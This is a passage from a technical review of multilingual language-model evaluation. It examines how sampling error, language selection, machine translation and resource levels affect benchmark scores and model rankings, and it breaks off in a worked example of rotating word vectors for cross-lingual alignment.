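An exact-match score on TyDiQA has a standard error of about 2.8 points on the smallest test set and 0.95 on the largest. Averaging over the eight languages would reduce this to about 1 point (2.8/√8) if every language had the smallest set, and to about 0.3 if every language had the largest. When two models are compared, the standard error of the difference depends mostly on how many questions exactly one of them answers correctly. If that happens on 20 percent of the smallest set's 323 questions, the standard error is about √(0.20/323), or 2.5 points.

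A number called the seed controls the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, fine-tuned mBERT on English names from WikiAnn five times with different seeds. Its average F1 over nine languages was 67.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. Averaging over nine languages didn't remove this noise, probably because each run produces one model that is tested on all nine, so a lucky or unlucky run affects many languages at once. If two equally good methods get one run each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3 × √2 = 1.8 points. With five runs each, it falls to 0.8.

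Accuracy in a single language can vary widely between training runs. In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT ten times on English documents to sort them by topic. Accuracy on English development data stayed between 96.8 and 97.7 percent, while accuracy in French ranged from 63.4 to 78.4 percent. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the widest range was 4.3 points, in Thai. Four published papers had reported accuracies from 56.5 to 73.2 percent for mBERT on the Japanese documents, using the same pretrained model and dataset.

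Keung and colleagues attribute much of the variation to choosing the final version of a model by its English score. When they compared versions saved during training, accuracy in English and in Japanese moved in the same direction only 42 percent of the time, less often than expected by chance. They suspect that mBERT loses some of its ability in other languages as it trains on English alone.

Papers usually present the average gain as evidence about multilingual ability in general, so the uncertainty from testing only a sample of languages matters. A company that serves only the tested languages can ignore it. If the gains in individual languages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their mean is 3/√8 = 1.06 with eight languages and 3/√39 = 0.48 with 39. A gain of 2 points on eight languages is then less than two standard errors from zero. The actual gains from mBERT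 to XLM-R on eight TyDiQA languages varied much more, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points, mostly because of Korean. Their mean is 2.0 with a standard error of 6.3.

More questions and more seeds make the measured gain in each tested language more precise, but they can't show what the gain would be in an untested one. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) simulated how much the choice of languages adds to the uncertainty, using F1 scores in 61 languages. When every repetition used the same 61 languages, the standard errors of the average were about 0.1 to 0.5 points, except for one of 1.19. When each repetition drew 61 languages at random from the list, allowing repeats, every standard error was at least 0.5, and many were much larger. Part of the increase probably comes from how the study weights languages. With the larger standard errors, many differences between models no longer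 looked large compared with their uncertainty.

### Why 40 languages may be worth 13

The formula 3/√n assumes that each language is a separate piece of evidence. Related languages are not, because a model that does well in Spanish will probably do well in Portuguese. Suppose that the languages come in families of m members each, and that gains within a family have a correlation of r. The list is then worth

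n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent languages. For example, 40 languages in eight families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 13.3. The standard error in the example above rises from 0.47 to 0.82, so a benchmark of 40 languages gives roughly the precision of 13 unrelated ones.

There is some evidence that real gains cluster in this way. In *Glot500*, Imani, Lin and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining the smaller version of XLM-R on text in 511 languages, most of them low-resource in the sense that XLM-R had not been trained on them. When tested on finding the translation of a Bible sentence, the resulting model, Glot500-m, beat the original by an average of 42.8 points in 22 Turkic languages, 19.9 in 91 Indo-European ones and 16.4 in 15 Mayan ones, counting a language once for each script it is written in. The score correlated more strongly with the amount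 of training text in a language and its closest relatives (0.44) than with the amount in that language alone (0.34).

Languages can also be alike in whether a model's pretraining data includes them. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained topic classifiers on mBERT's vectors in one language and tested them in another, for 194 languages. Accuracy averaged 68.3 percent when mBERT's pretraining data included both languages and 33.2 percent when it included neither. Results on ten languages from ten families, all in the pretraining data, may therefore be weak evidence of how a model performs on a language outside it.

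Adding languages reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a biased selection rule. In the invented example, a rule that admits three well-supplied languages for every one that isn't gives an average of +1.25 whether the benchmark has 40 languages or 400. With 400, the standard error would be smaller, so people would be more confident in a number that is wrong for languages in general. XTREME's rule, which starts from the 100 largest Wikipedias, has this problem whenever gains depend on the amount of text. Newer benchmarks are also biased in which languages they include. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 recent benchmarks covering 219 languages and found almost nothing from Oceania, the Americas or Central Asia.

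### Uneven progress on XTREME

Averages over tasks, like averages over languages, can hide uneven gains. By April 2021, multilingual models had raised the overall score on XTREME from 55.8 to 81.4. XLM-R, the best model at the benchmark's release, already scored well above 55.8, so the best score rose by less, though still by more than 13 points. The gap between the best model and human performance shrank from roughly 25 points to less than 12. Ruder and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from retrieval, which involves finding a sentence's translation among many candidates. The retrieval score rose from 47.7 with mBERT to 92.7 with VECO, a later model. Scores on question answering and on tagging, which includes finding names, improved only slightly.

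Later models have long overtaken the ones on that leaderboard, but these figures show how a large average gain can come mainly from one kind of task. VECO and similar models learned from parallel text, which made their pretraining resemble the retrieval task. Ruder and colleagues found that this didn't help much on the other tasks. Even in retrieval, the models struggled with a few low-resource languages, while their scores on most other languages were high and close together. The leaderboard also compared models trained on different data, so the gains did not come only from better methods.

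XTREME-R dropped two of the old tasks because models had little room left to improve on them. One was PAWS-X, in which models judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Choenni and colleagues object that PAWS-X covers only seven languages, so nobody had checked whether models could do the task in most of the languages they were trained on. They argue that a task should stay until models do well in at least all of those languages.

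### When the order of models changes

An average can be misleading about the size of a gain and still rank two models correctly. But changing the list of languages can also change which model comes first. Imani and colleagues compared Glot500-m with the larger version of XLM-R, which has 560 million parameters to Glot500-m's 395 million. They averaged over five seeds and reported separate means for languages that are in XLM-R's pretraining data and languages that are not:

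| Task | Languages XLM-R covers: XLM-R / Glot500-m | Other languages: XLM-R / Glot500-m | All: XLM-R / Glot500-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (WikiAnn) | 66.0 / 63.9 (89 languages) | 51.8 / 60.7 (75) | 59.5 / 62.4 |
| Parts of speech | 78.4 / 76.0 (63) | 43.5 / 62.3 (28) | 67.7 / 71.8 |
| Text classification | 60.5 / 54.7 (90) | 13.9 / 46.6 (264) | 25.8 / 48.7 |

In all three tasks, XLM-R scores higher than Glot500-m on the languages XLM-R covers but lower on the whole list. On WikiAnn, it leads by 2.1 points in the covered languages and trails by 8.9 in the others. By the formula from the invented example, the two models tie when the other languages make up 2.1/(2.1 + 8.9), or 19 percent, of the list. With 89 covered languages, that takes about 21 others. The exact figure is unreliable because the WikiAnn labels are automatic, but the ranking also reverses in part-of-speech tagging, which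 doesn't use WikiAnn labels. On the other three tasks, Glot500-m was ahead in both groups, so the choice of languages didn't affect the ranking.

Choenni and colleagues used machine translation to extend tests to many more languages. The next table compares each model's average score over the original test languages with its average over the widened list. BLOOMz and Aya are generative models trained on 46 and 101 languages, respectively. In XCOPA, a model picks the more plausible of two answers about everyday events, and in XStoryCloze it picks the more likely of two endings to a short story, so guessing gives 50 percent on both.

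| Test | Languages | XLM-R | BLOOMz | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | original | 70.3 | 73.7 | 83.7 |
| XCOPA | widened | 69.2 | 62.3 | 82.0 |
| XStoryCloze | original | 78.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 |
| XStoryCloze | widened | 77.2 | 71.6 | 87.7 |

BLOOMz beats XLM-R by three or four points on the original languages but trails it by six or seven on the widened list. Choenni and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples but gave BLOOMz only instructions, and the widened list has 196 languages for XLM-R and 168 for BLOOMz. The reversal is only suggestive, though one would expect it because BLOOMz learned from half as many languages. Aya scores highest on both lists.

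The best training method can also depend on which languages are tested. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether English is the best source language for zero-shot transfer. They measured each result as a percentage of the model's score when trained in the target language. On PAWS-X, fine-tuning mBERT on Chinese instead of English gained an average of 5.8 points in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and lost an average of 3.5 in English, German, Spanish and French. Across all seven languages, Chinese was ahead by 0.5 points. If one of the East Asian languages were replaced with another Latin-script language that had the average 3.5-point loss, English would be ahead by 0.8 points.

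Turc and colleagues conclude that German and Russian are often better source languages than English. On XNLI with mBERT, using German instead of English as the source raised the average score over 15 languages by 2.0 points. But it lowered the average by 0.5 points in the three languages they class as low-resource and written in Latin script, because a 4.5-point loss in Swahili outweighed small gains in Turkish and Vietnamese.

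The average gain can be positive when most languages don't gain. In *An Efficient Approach for Studying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2024) gave mBERT a little extra pretraining in one language and measured how its scores changed in others. For part-of-speech tagging, Kinyarwanda was the most helpful of the 38 languages they used for pretraining. It raised scores by 0.41 percent on average, but only 40 of the 114 target languages improved. On TyDiQA, extra pretraining in Japanese raised the average by 0.1 percent, but only four of the nine languages improved. A few large improvements are enough to produce average gains this small. None of the 38 languages helped every target language.

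### Does a fixed list still rank methods fairly?

One could object that the choice of languages matters less for comparing models than for absolute scores. Every model is tested on the same languages, so a list that is too easy should raise all their scores, and the better method should still rank first.

One can think of a model's score in a language as the sum of its general strength, the difficulty of that language's test, and how well the model suits that language in particular. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the difficulty but not the difference in how well each model suits the language. If that difference is unrelated to how the benchmark chose its languages, a fixed list of languages ranks the models fairly, apart from noise. If one model suits high-resource languages better and the list is mostly made up of them, the list favours that model.

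Much of the evidence that rankings are often stable comes from tests of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) ranked such models in Slavic languages with 15 ways of combining scores and several selections of datasets, and the order changed little. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, did a similar analysis on MTEB, a large public benchmark for these models. In English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish, large models built from generative ones often stayed near the top of a task's ranking whichever datasets were used, though few were strong across all tasks.

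But these studies mostly vary the datasets and the scoring within a language, which is possible only for languages with several datasets. In MTEB, 798 of 1,037 languages have just one, so Gjorgjevikj and colleagues had to leave them out. The Slavic study also warns that a ranking can look stable only because it is based on a single dataset. Stable rankings in Hindi and Spanish are therefore weak evidence about languages with little labelled data.

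Direct comparisons between a multilingual list and a single language are rarer. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, compared 55 models' ranks on it with their ranks on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard. Most models ranked similarly on both, and a model outside the multilingual leaderboard's top group rarely led in Portuguese. But Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which Gjorgjevikj and colleagues had found to be reliably good at several tasks in their five languages, ranked third on the multilingual leaderboard and 49th in Brazilian Portuguese. *MTEB-BR* suggests that the multilingual leaderboard relies heavily on data that originated in English, so the cause may be the kind of text rather than the language itself. A good multilingual rank therefore didn't guarantee a good rank in Portuguese, even though Portuguese has plenty of text.

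A fixed list of languages is probably good enough for rejecting weak models and for comparing models trained on a similar mix of languages, provided the gap in scores is larger than the noise. It is much less reliable when the models were trained on different languages, as XLM-R and Glot500-m were. It is also less reliable for methods that need a resource only some languages have, such as parallel text.

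## What happens to scores when many more languages are tested?

Checking whether a short list of languages is misleading requires scores for the languages it leaves out. Several teams have produced such scores, for about 100 to 200 languages at a time. In most of their experiments, the languages with the least text do worst, often by more than one would expect from the short lists. The size of the drop depends on the source of the test sentences and the baseline the model is compared with.

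### mBERT on 99 languages

Until 2020, researchers had tested mBERT on only about a third of its 104 languages. Wu and Dredze tested it on finding names in the 99 that WikiAnn covers. They did not use zero-shot transfer. They fine-tuned mBERT on labelled sentences in each language and tested it in the same language. As a baseline they took the scores that Pan and colleagues, who built WikiAnn, had published for their own name tagger. The table gives the average F1 for languages grouped by the size of their Wikipedia:

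| Size of Wikipedia | Languages | Baseline | mBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 22 MB | 10 | 92.2 | 81.7 | −10.5 |
| 22 to 44 MB | 19 | 83.2 | 77.4 | −5.8 |
| 44 to 88 MB | 12 | 88.0 | 85.8 | −2.2 |
| 88 MB to 1.4 GB | 47 | 87.9 | 91.6 | +3.7 |
| over 1.4 GB | 11 | 90.3 | 86.7 | −3.6 |
| All | 99 | 87.7 | 86.6 | −1.1 |

mBERT leads the baseline by 2.4 points on the 58 languages with the largest Wikipedias but trails it by 1.1 points over all 99 languages. It does worst on the languages with the smallest Wikipedias, even though its developers repeated text from such languages during pretraining to give them more weight.

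mBERT also trails in the 11 languages with the largest Wikipedias. Wu and Dredze take this as a sign that high-resource languages would do better with a model of their own. But more than half of that deficit comes from Cebuano, where mBERT scores 72.4 and the baseline 96.3. A computer program wrote most of the Cebuano Wikipedia, so its size is a poor guide to how much ordinary Cebuano text mBERT saw.

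The baseline has an unfair advantage because it was tested on labels that the same kind of tagger had helped produce. Pan and colleagues trained one tagger per language on 70 percent of its selected sentences and tested it on the rest, but self-training had already added that kind of tagger's confident answers to the data. They describe the scores as an estimate of how predictable the silver-standard labels are. Their Yoruba tagger gets an F1 of 94.0 on Wikipedia but 37.6 on news and forum text that people labelled. A tagger of the same design trained on human labels gets 55.1 on that text.

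The two systems may also have had different amounts of training data. Wu and Dredze mention languages with only 100 labelled sentences, the smallest training set size in the balanced release of WikiAnn. If they used that release, mBERT learned to find Yoruba names from 100 labelled sentences, while the baseline probably had many times more. mBERT's 10.5-point deficit is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than a simpler system at finding names in Yoruba.

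mBERT's own scores still fall sharply in the smallest Wikipedias, whatever the baseline. Wu and Dredze tried to find out why with a regression, which estimates how much F1 changes with each possible cause. Taken alone, doubling the number of labelled sentences goes with a gain of 3.5 points, and doubling the size of the Wikipedia with a gain of 1.5. With both in the same equation, the effect of labelled sentences stays at 2.9 points and the effect of Wikipedia size turns negative, at −1.4. Small Wikipedias yield few labelled sentences, so the two causes are hard to separate. The human-labelled tests of grammar in the same study can't settle the matter, because only one of their languages, Irish, has a Wikipedia under 44 MB.

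One possible explanation is that small languages get crowded out when a hundred languages share a model. Wu and Dredze tested this by training separate models from scratch on the Wikipedias of Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, with four settings for each language. At finding names, the best single-language model lost to mBERT in all four:

| Language | Tokens in Wikipedia | Best single-language model | mBERT |
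|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 21.8 million | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Afrikaans | 28.8 million | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Mongolian | 6.4 million | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| Yoruba | 0.9 million | 80.2 | 80.5 |

Adding Dutch text to the Afrikaans model raised its score by about one point, and adding Lithuanian to the Latvian model raised it by 0.2. So sharing a model seems to help these languages, and the shortage of text hurts them. Each model trained for only about 20 hours on one graphics card, and the Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped. Yoruba and Mongolian had too little text for longer training to help.

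### Four tests in 198 languages

Most tasks have no labelled tests in anything like 99 languages. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) created such tests by machine translation in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, the published version of the study by Choenni and colleagues in which BLOOMz fell behind XLM-R on a longer list of languages. They used NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, to translate XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze into 198 languages, one sentence at a time.

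The team gave BLOOMz and Aya English instructions alone and did not test them on PAWS-X because it had been part of their training. Neither model ever gave the third possible answer in XNLI, so the team reduced that test to yes-or-no questions for them.

They grouped languages by their share of each model's pretraining data: at least 1 percent is high-resource, 0.1 to 1 percent is mid-resource, and anything below that is low-resource. The low-resource group has 30 languages for XLM-R, 21 for BLOOMz and 57 for Aya. Unseen languages, with no pretraining data, form a group of over 100 for each model. The next table compares the languages on each test's original list with all the translated languages in the same group:

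| Model | Test | High-resource: original / widened | Low-resource: original / widened | Change in low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | XNLI | 82.2 / 81.5 | 74.4 / 71.9 | −2.5 |
| XLM-R | XCOPA | 71.6 / 71.8 | 66.4 / 61.7 | −4.7 |
| XLM-R | XStoryCloze | 85.5 / 83.1 | 74.1 / 69.9 | −4.2 |
| BLOOMz | XNLI (yes or no) | 72.8 / 73.0 | 70.9 / 68.3 | −2.6 |
| BLOOMz | XCOPA | 76.9 / 79.0 | 63.0 / 54.3 | −8.7 |
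| BLOOMz | XStoryCloze | 86.2 / 87.9 | 79.4 / 64.5 | −14.9 |
| Aya | XNLI (yes or no) | 78.4 / 77.8 | 73.5 / 75.5 | +2.0 |
| Aya | XCOPA | 83.7 / 86.3 | 82.8 / 79.8 | −3.0 |
| Aya | XStoryCloze | 85.8 / 89.7 | 85.5 / 86.4 | +0.9 |

PAWS-X is missing because its original list has no low-resource languages. On the other tests, scores for high-resource languages on the original lists are usually within about two points of those on the widened lists. For low-resource languages, the original lists overstate the scores of XLM-R and BLOOMz on every test. Aya, whose makers put more weight on low-resource languages, scores slightly higher on the widened list in two of three tests.

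Rajaee and colleagues put the overestimate at "up to 4" points in their introduction, 8.7 in their results and conclusion, and 7 in the 2024 version. The largest gap in their table is 14.9 points, for BLOOMz on XStoryCloze.

The original lists are so unreliable for low-resource languages partly because they include hardly any of them. BLOOMz's low-resource scores on the original lists (70.9, 63.0 and 79.4) match its scores in Swahili alone, and XLM-R's 74.4 on XNLI matches its Swahili score. These rows therefore compare Swahili with an average of 21 or 30 languages, most of which have far less text. According to *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), BLOOM, the model from which BLOOMz was made, had only 0.07 MB of Akan in its 1.61 TB of training data.

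XLM-R's result on XCOPA is less certain than the others. Rajaee and colleagues state that every score in the comparison comes from machine-translated text. But elsewhere in the paper, XLM-R scores 66 in Swahili on the human translation and 58 on the machine translation, and the comparison table lists 66.4 for Swahili. If that is the human-translation score, XLM-R's 4.7-point gap on XCOPA combines results from human and machine translations. Using the machine-translation score would put Swahili below the average of the 30 languages.

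The widened averages also seem to leave out the hardest languages for two of the models. BLOOMz's averages match a mean over the 37 languages in its pretraining data, so they seem to exclude the other 131 languages tested. Aya's averages seem to exclude 103 languages. Since scores generally drop further in unseen languages, BLOOMz's scores probably fell more on the longer list than its averages suggest.

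### Could bad translation explain the drop?

A model may understand Wolof well enough and still fail on a test sentence that was garbled in translation. Machine translation is worse for languages with fewer resources. Rajaee and colleagues scored NLLB's translations by how much their characters and words overlapped with human translations of the same sentences. The average score was 52.5 for XLM-R's high-resource languages, 46.1 for its low-resource languages and 40.3 for languages it wasn't trained on.

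They ran several checks, but their introduction and results section give conflicting accounts of the findings. The average difference in the models' accuracy between human and machine translations is less than 1.5 points in the introduction and about 2.6 in the results. The introduction also reports a moderate link between translation quality and this difference, whereas the results section reports no significant link between translation quality and model performance. Aya's accuracy on XStoryCloze falls by more than either average on machine translations, losing about 4.7 points across the ten languages and 8 points in Russian, which has plenty of text.

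The team also used another model, Gemma 3, to count serious translation errors. On XCOPA, it counted an average of 0.67 per item in Italian, 1.19 in Swahili and 2.30 in Quechua. Removing the items with more than two errors narrowed the gap between scores on machine-translated and human-translated tests in 12 of 35 combinations of test and language, left it unchanged in 19 and widened it in 4, although it should have brought the scores closer together.

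All these checks cover only languages that already had a human translation, which are mostly ones that NLLB translates well. For the other 170 or so languages, nobody knows how much translation lowers accuracy. Bad translation doesn't always lower scores. XLM-R did better on the machine translations of XCOPA than on the human ones in Quechua (59 against 49) and Haitian Creole (57 against 50), neither of which is in its pretraining data. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that the machine translations keep patterns from English that make them easier.

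Aya's results are the best evidence within the study that translation is not the main cause. Aya averages 86.4 on XStoryCloze in 57 languages that are low-resource in its own pretraining data, which it could not do if most of the translations were unusable. The argument is weaker for BLOOMz's 21 low-resource languages, which are a different and probably harder group.

Professional translation gives a cleaner test. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on FLORES-200, a set of English sentences that professional translators had put into about 200 languages. Four English speakers labelled the topic of each English sentence, such as health or travel, and the team copied the labels to the translations. This produced the same test in 205 languages and dialects, with 701 training sentences and 204 test sentences in each. XLM-R, fine-tuned separately in each language, scored 92.1 percent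 in English and 75.9 percent on average. When it was fine-tuned only on the English examples, the average was 69.1 percent.

Adelani and colleagues also trained a simple classifier with no pretraining, which looks only at which words and short word sequences occur in a sentence. Its results are a useful control, because they show whether the task itself gets harder in some languages:

| Languages | Simple classifier | XLM-R |
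|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9 | 92.1 |
| Turkic (11) | 64.8 | 85.1 |
| Atlantic-Congo (34) | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Nilotic (5) | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| Mande (2) | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| All | 62.8 | 75.9 |

The simple classifier does about as well in the Nilotic languages of East Africa as in English, so the translated sentences contain about as many clues to their topic as the English ones. XLM-R scores 32 points higher than the simple classifier in English but lower in the Nilotic, Mande and Atlantic-Congo languages, so its pretraining is of little use there. With only 204 test sentences, a single language's score is uncertain by several points. The four annotators agreed only moderately on the topics, which probably lowers scores in every language.

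SIB-200 also undoes one of the reversals seen on longer language lists. When Glot500-m's makers compared it with XLM-R on classifying text in 354 languages, Glot500-m won by a wide margin. On SIB-200, XLM-R wins by 75.9 to 64.2, and Glot500-m does best in only three of the 205 languages. Adelani and colleagues suggest that Glot500-m was both trained and tested on religious text, whereas SIB-200 consists of news and travel writing. Very long language lists often depend on the Bible because few other texts exist in so many languages, so a model can rank higher on them because it was trained on the Bible.

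### Large models against word-pair counts

Chang and colleagues used a more basic test that needs no labels. They measured how well a model predicts the next word, using perplexity, which is lower when the model gives real text a higher probability. They gave each model the first half of a FLORES sentence and measured the probability it assigned to the second half.

Goldfish is a set of 1,154 small models covering 350 languages. Each model was trained on at most 1 GB of text in one language and has at most 125 million parameters. Each language also has a bigram model, which is little more than a table of how often one token follows another, so it ignores everything before the previous token.

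The bigram models had lower perplexity than XGLM, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters, in 24 of 102 languages. They beat BLOOM, with 7.1 billion, in 20 of 46, or 43 percent. The next table gives the average perplexity for 100 languages, grouped by the largest amount of text used for a Goldfish model:

| Text for the Goldfish model | Languages | Goldfish | Bigram | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
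| 1 GB | 73 | 76.9 | 112.3 | 78.6 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 132.6 | 143.9 |
| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 130.5 | 148.3 | 183.1 |
| All | 100 | 85.3 | 118.6 | 98.2 |

Averaged over all 100 languages, XGLM does much better than the bigram models. In the 27 languages with less text, it does worse than they do, by 151 to 136 on average.

The Goldfish result looks like the opposite of Wu and Dredze's, whose single-language models lost to mBERT. The difference probably comes from the training data. Wu and Dredze trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues merged several large collections, so in some languages their small models and bigrams learned from far more text than the multilingual models had. XGLM, for example, had 0.01 GB of Quechua, 7,000 times less than its Norwegian text. So losing to bigrams is good evidence that a multilingual model learned very little of a language, but weak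 evidence against multilingual training.

Results from two other models support this reading. A 7.5-billion-parameter version of XGLM, trained on only 30 fairly high-resource languages, never did worse than a bigram model. MaLA-500, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 534 languages, did worse than the bigram model in 11 of 175 languages.

The small Goldfish models predicted the next word well but did poorly on reasoning. They scored 55.1 percent on XCOPA and 52.3 percent on XStoryCloze, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and most of the small multilingual models they were compared with did about the same. They did better on MultiBLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, averaging 78.8 percent in 74 languages, against 78.0 for a version of Gemma 3 with eight times as many parameters. XGLM and BLOOM are old models, and bigrams probably beat today's models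 in a smaller share of languages.

### Results from 2026, by tier

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), the most detailed recent study of how scores vary with a language's resources, also uses MultiBLiMP and covers all 101 of its languages. It tested six open-weight model families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Each of the 121,305 items is a pair of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets an item right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

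Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages by the number of tokens in CommonCrawl, because the makers of these models have not published their training data. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each family, before the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The last two columns show how much two families gained from one generation to the next:

| Tokens in CommonCrawl | Languages | Average accuracy | Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 |
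|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | +1.6 | +5.3 |
| under 10 million | 36 | 65.3 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| All | 101 | 81.9 | +1.4 | +3.1 |

If the benchmark covered only the 45 best-supplied languages, average accuracy would be 94.5 instead of 81.9, and the gain from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 would be 2.2 points instead of 3.1. Testing more languages makes progress look faster here because the models were already close to 100 percent in the best-supplied languages and had little room to improve.

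The languages with the least text gained the most points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 but had the smallest share of their errors removed. Gemma 4 made about 6 percent fewer errors than Gemma 3 in these 36 languages, and about 31 percent fewer in the 38 languages with 1 to 100 billion tokens.

The lowest tier is mixed, and its average needs careful interpretation. It includes Gothic, Hittite and other dead languages, which chat assistants don't need to support. Accuracy within the tier has a standard deviation of about 20 points, and its languages have fewer test items. All the items test agreement, mostly between a subject and its verb, so they cover only a small part of grammar.

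Scores also depend on how the models are tested. When scored by probability, the chat version of Gemma 4 does worse than the chat version of Gemma 3 (76.1 to 79.5). When Chen and Jumelet asked the models outright which sentence was correct, Gemma 4 did better (82.3 to 74.0). Chat training lowered accuracy in every tier. The largest Gemma 3 model lost 7 percent of its above-chance score in the seven best-resourced languages and 21 percent in the lowest tier.

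Putting a short sentence in the test language before each item, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, raised accuracy, with the largest gains in low-resource languages. Some of the low scores in the lowest tier may therefore occur because the model did not recognise the language. Another AI model wrote these sentences and a second one checked them, but the full sentence could not be produced in 14 languages.

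*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) shows the same pattern with different tests. It compares small models that reason step by step in the language of the question, across four tiers of language resources. In the top tier, Qwen3.5-4B beats Tiny Aya L2-Thinker by 61.5 percent to 58.8. In the bottom tier, Qwen3.5-4B trails by more than 25 percent and writes much longer chains of reasoning.

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 questions about the grammar of 100 languages. Scores for English, German, French, Spanish and Mandarin were among the highest, and the lowest were mostly for languages with hardly any presence online, such as Barasano and Kutenai. These scores measure what a model knows about a language, which can differ from how well it reads or writes it. A model could have learned facts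 about Barasano from a grammar book written in English without ever seeing a Barasano sentence.

### Where low-resource languages do better than expected

The amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of some individual scores. Rajaee and colleagues list XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI for every language, and guessing would score 33 percent:

| Language | In XLM-R's pretraining data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
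| Bosnian | a little | 82.4 |
| Oromo | a little | 56.5 |
| Swahili | yes | 74.4 |
| Venetian | no | 75.4 |
| Occitan | no | 71.1 |
| Luxembourgish | no | 50.6 |
| Igbo | no | 41.3 |
| Yoruba | no | 38.9 |

Bosnian is nearly the same language as Croatian and Serbian, which have far more text. Venetian and Occitan are close to Italian, French and Spanish. XLM-R was not trained on Venetian, as far as its makers report, yet it scores slightly higher in it than in Swahili. Yoruba and Igbo have no close relatives with plenty of text, and XLM-R scores barely above chance in them. Relatedness doesn't explain everything, since Luxembourgish is close to German and XLM-R still scores only 50.6 in it.

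On XNLI, XLM-R's average over the unseen languages is about 18 points above guessing. That average combines higher-scoring languages like Venetian with many that score around 40, so it describes neither group well. On PAWS-X, the unseen languages average 29 points above guessing, and even Yoruba reaches 74.0. A model can probably beat guessing on PAWS-X by comparing the two sentences' words and word order, so a high score there is weaker evidence of understanding.

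Choenni and colleagues doubted that unseen languages benefit from large-scale pretraining at all, because a much simpler network, trained on English XNLI with ready-made word vectors, also did well. But all 16 languages in their comparison are in XLM-R's pretraining data, so the comparison can't test the claim about unseen languages. XLM-R also scores 4 to 13 points higher than the simpler network in 15 of the 16.

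A modest amount of pretraining text in a language can be enough for a model to do an easy task in it. Adelani and colleagues found that XLM-R scored above 80 percent on SIB-200 in almost every language with at least 0.1 GB of pretraining text, and that its accuracy rose little beyond 1 GB. In languages that XLM-R had seen in pretraining, training on English examples also worked about as well as training on examples in the language itself. The simple classifier was weak in these same languages, which shows that XLM-R's advantage came from pretraining.

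Newer models show the same advantage for languages with large relatives. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models on a comprehension task in 12 languages. The models did worse than people in every language, but scored higher in several Romance languages than in English, including some with less text. The paper considers several possible explanations, including a language's closeness to Spanish and English, tokenisation and the amount of training data. Twelve languages from five families are too few to separate these causes, or to show how models would perform in a low-resource language without a large relative.

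## How do cross-lingual alignment methods work, and do their gains hold up?

Cross-lingual alignment usually makes the vectors of translations more similar than pretraining alone does. It greatly improves the search for a sentence's translation, but the gains on other zero-shot tasks are small, and several disappear in more careful tests.

### Rotating one language onto another

Word-level methods need pairs of words that translate each other. Researchers usually get them by running a word aligner over parallel text. The aligner uses many translated sentences to work out which words correspond, but it makes mistakes, so some of the pairs are wrong.

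The simplest method, linear mapping, leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms the vectors that it produces. Let sᵢ be the vector of an English word and tᵢ the vector of its Spanish translation, each written as a row of numbers. The method finds the matrix W that makes this total as small as possible:

total = Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − tᵢW‖²

Each term is the squared distance between an English vector and the transformed vector of its translation. Researchers usually require W to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or mirror the vectors but not stretch them.

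Real vectors have 768 numbers or more, but two are enough for an example:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| ate | (1, 0) |
| apple | (0, 1) |
| comió ("ate") | (0.8, 0.6) |
| manzana ("apple") | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The Spanish vectors are the English ones turned by about 37 degrees. The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) turns them back. For "comió", the result is

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = (1, 0)

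which is the vector of "ate". "Manzana" lands on (0, 1) in the same way, and the matrix also applies to Spanish words that were in none of the pairs.

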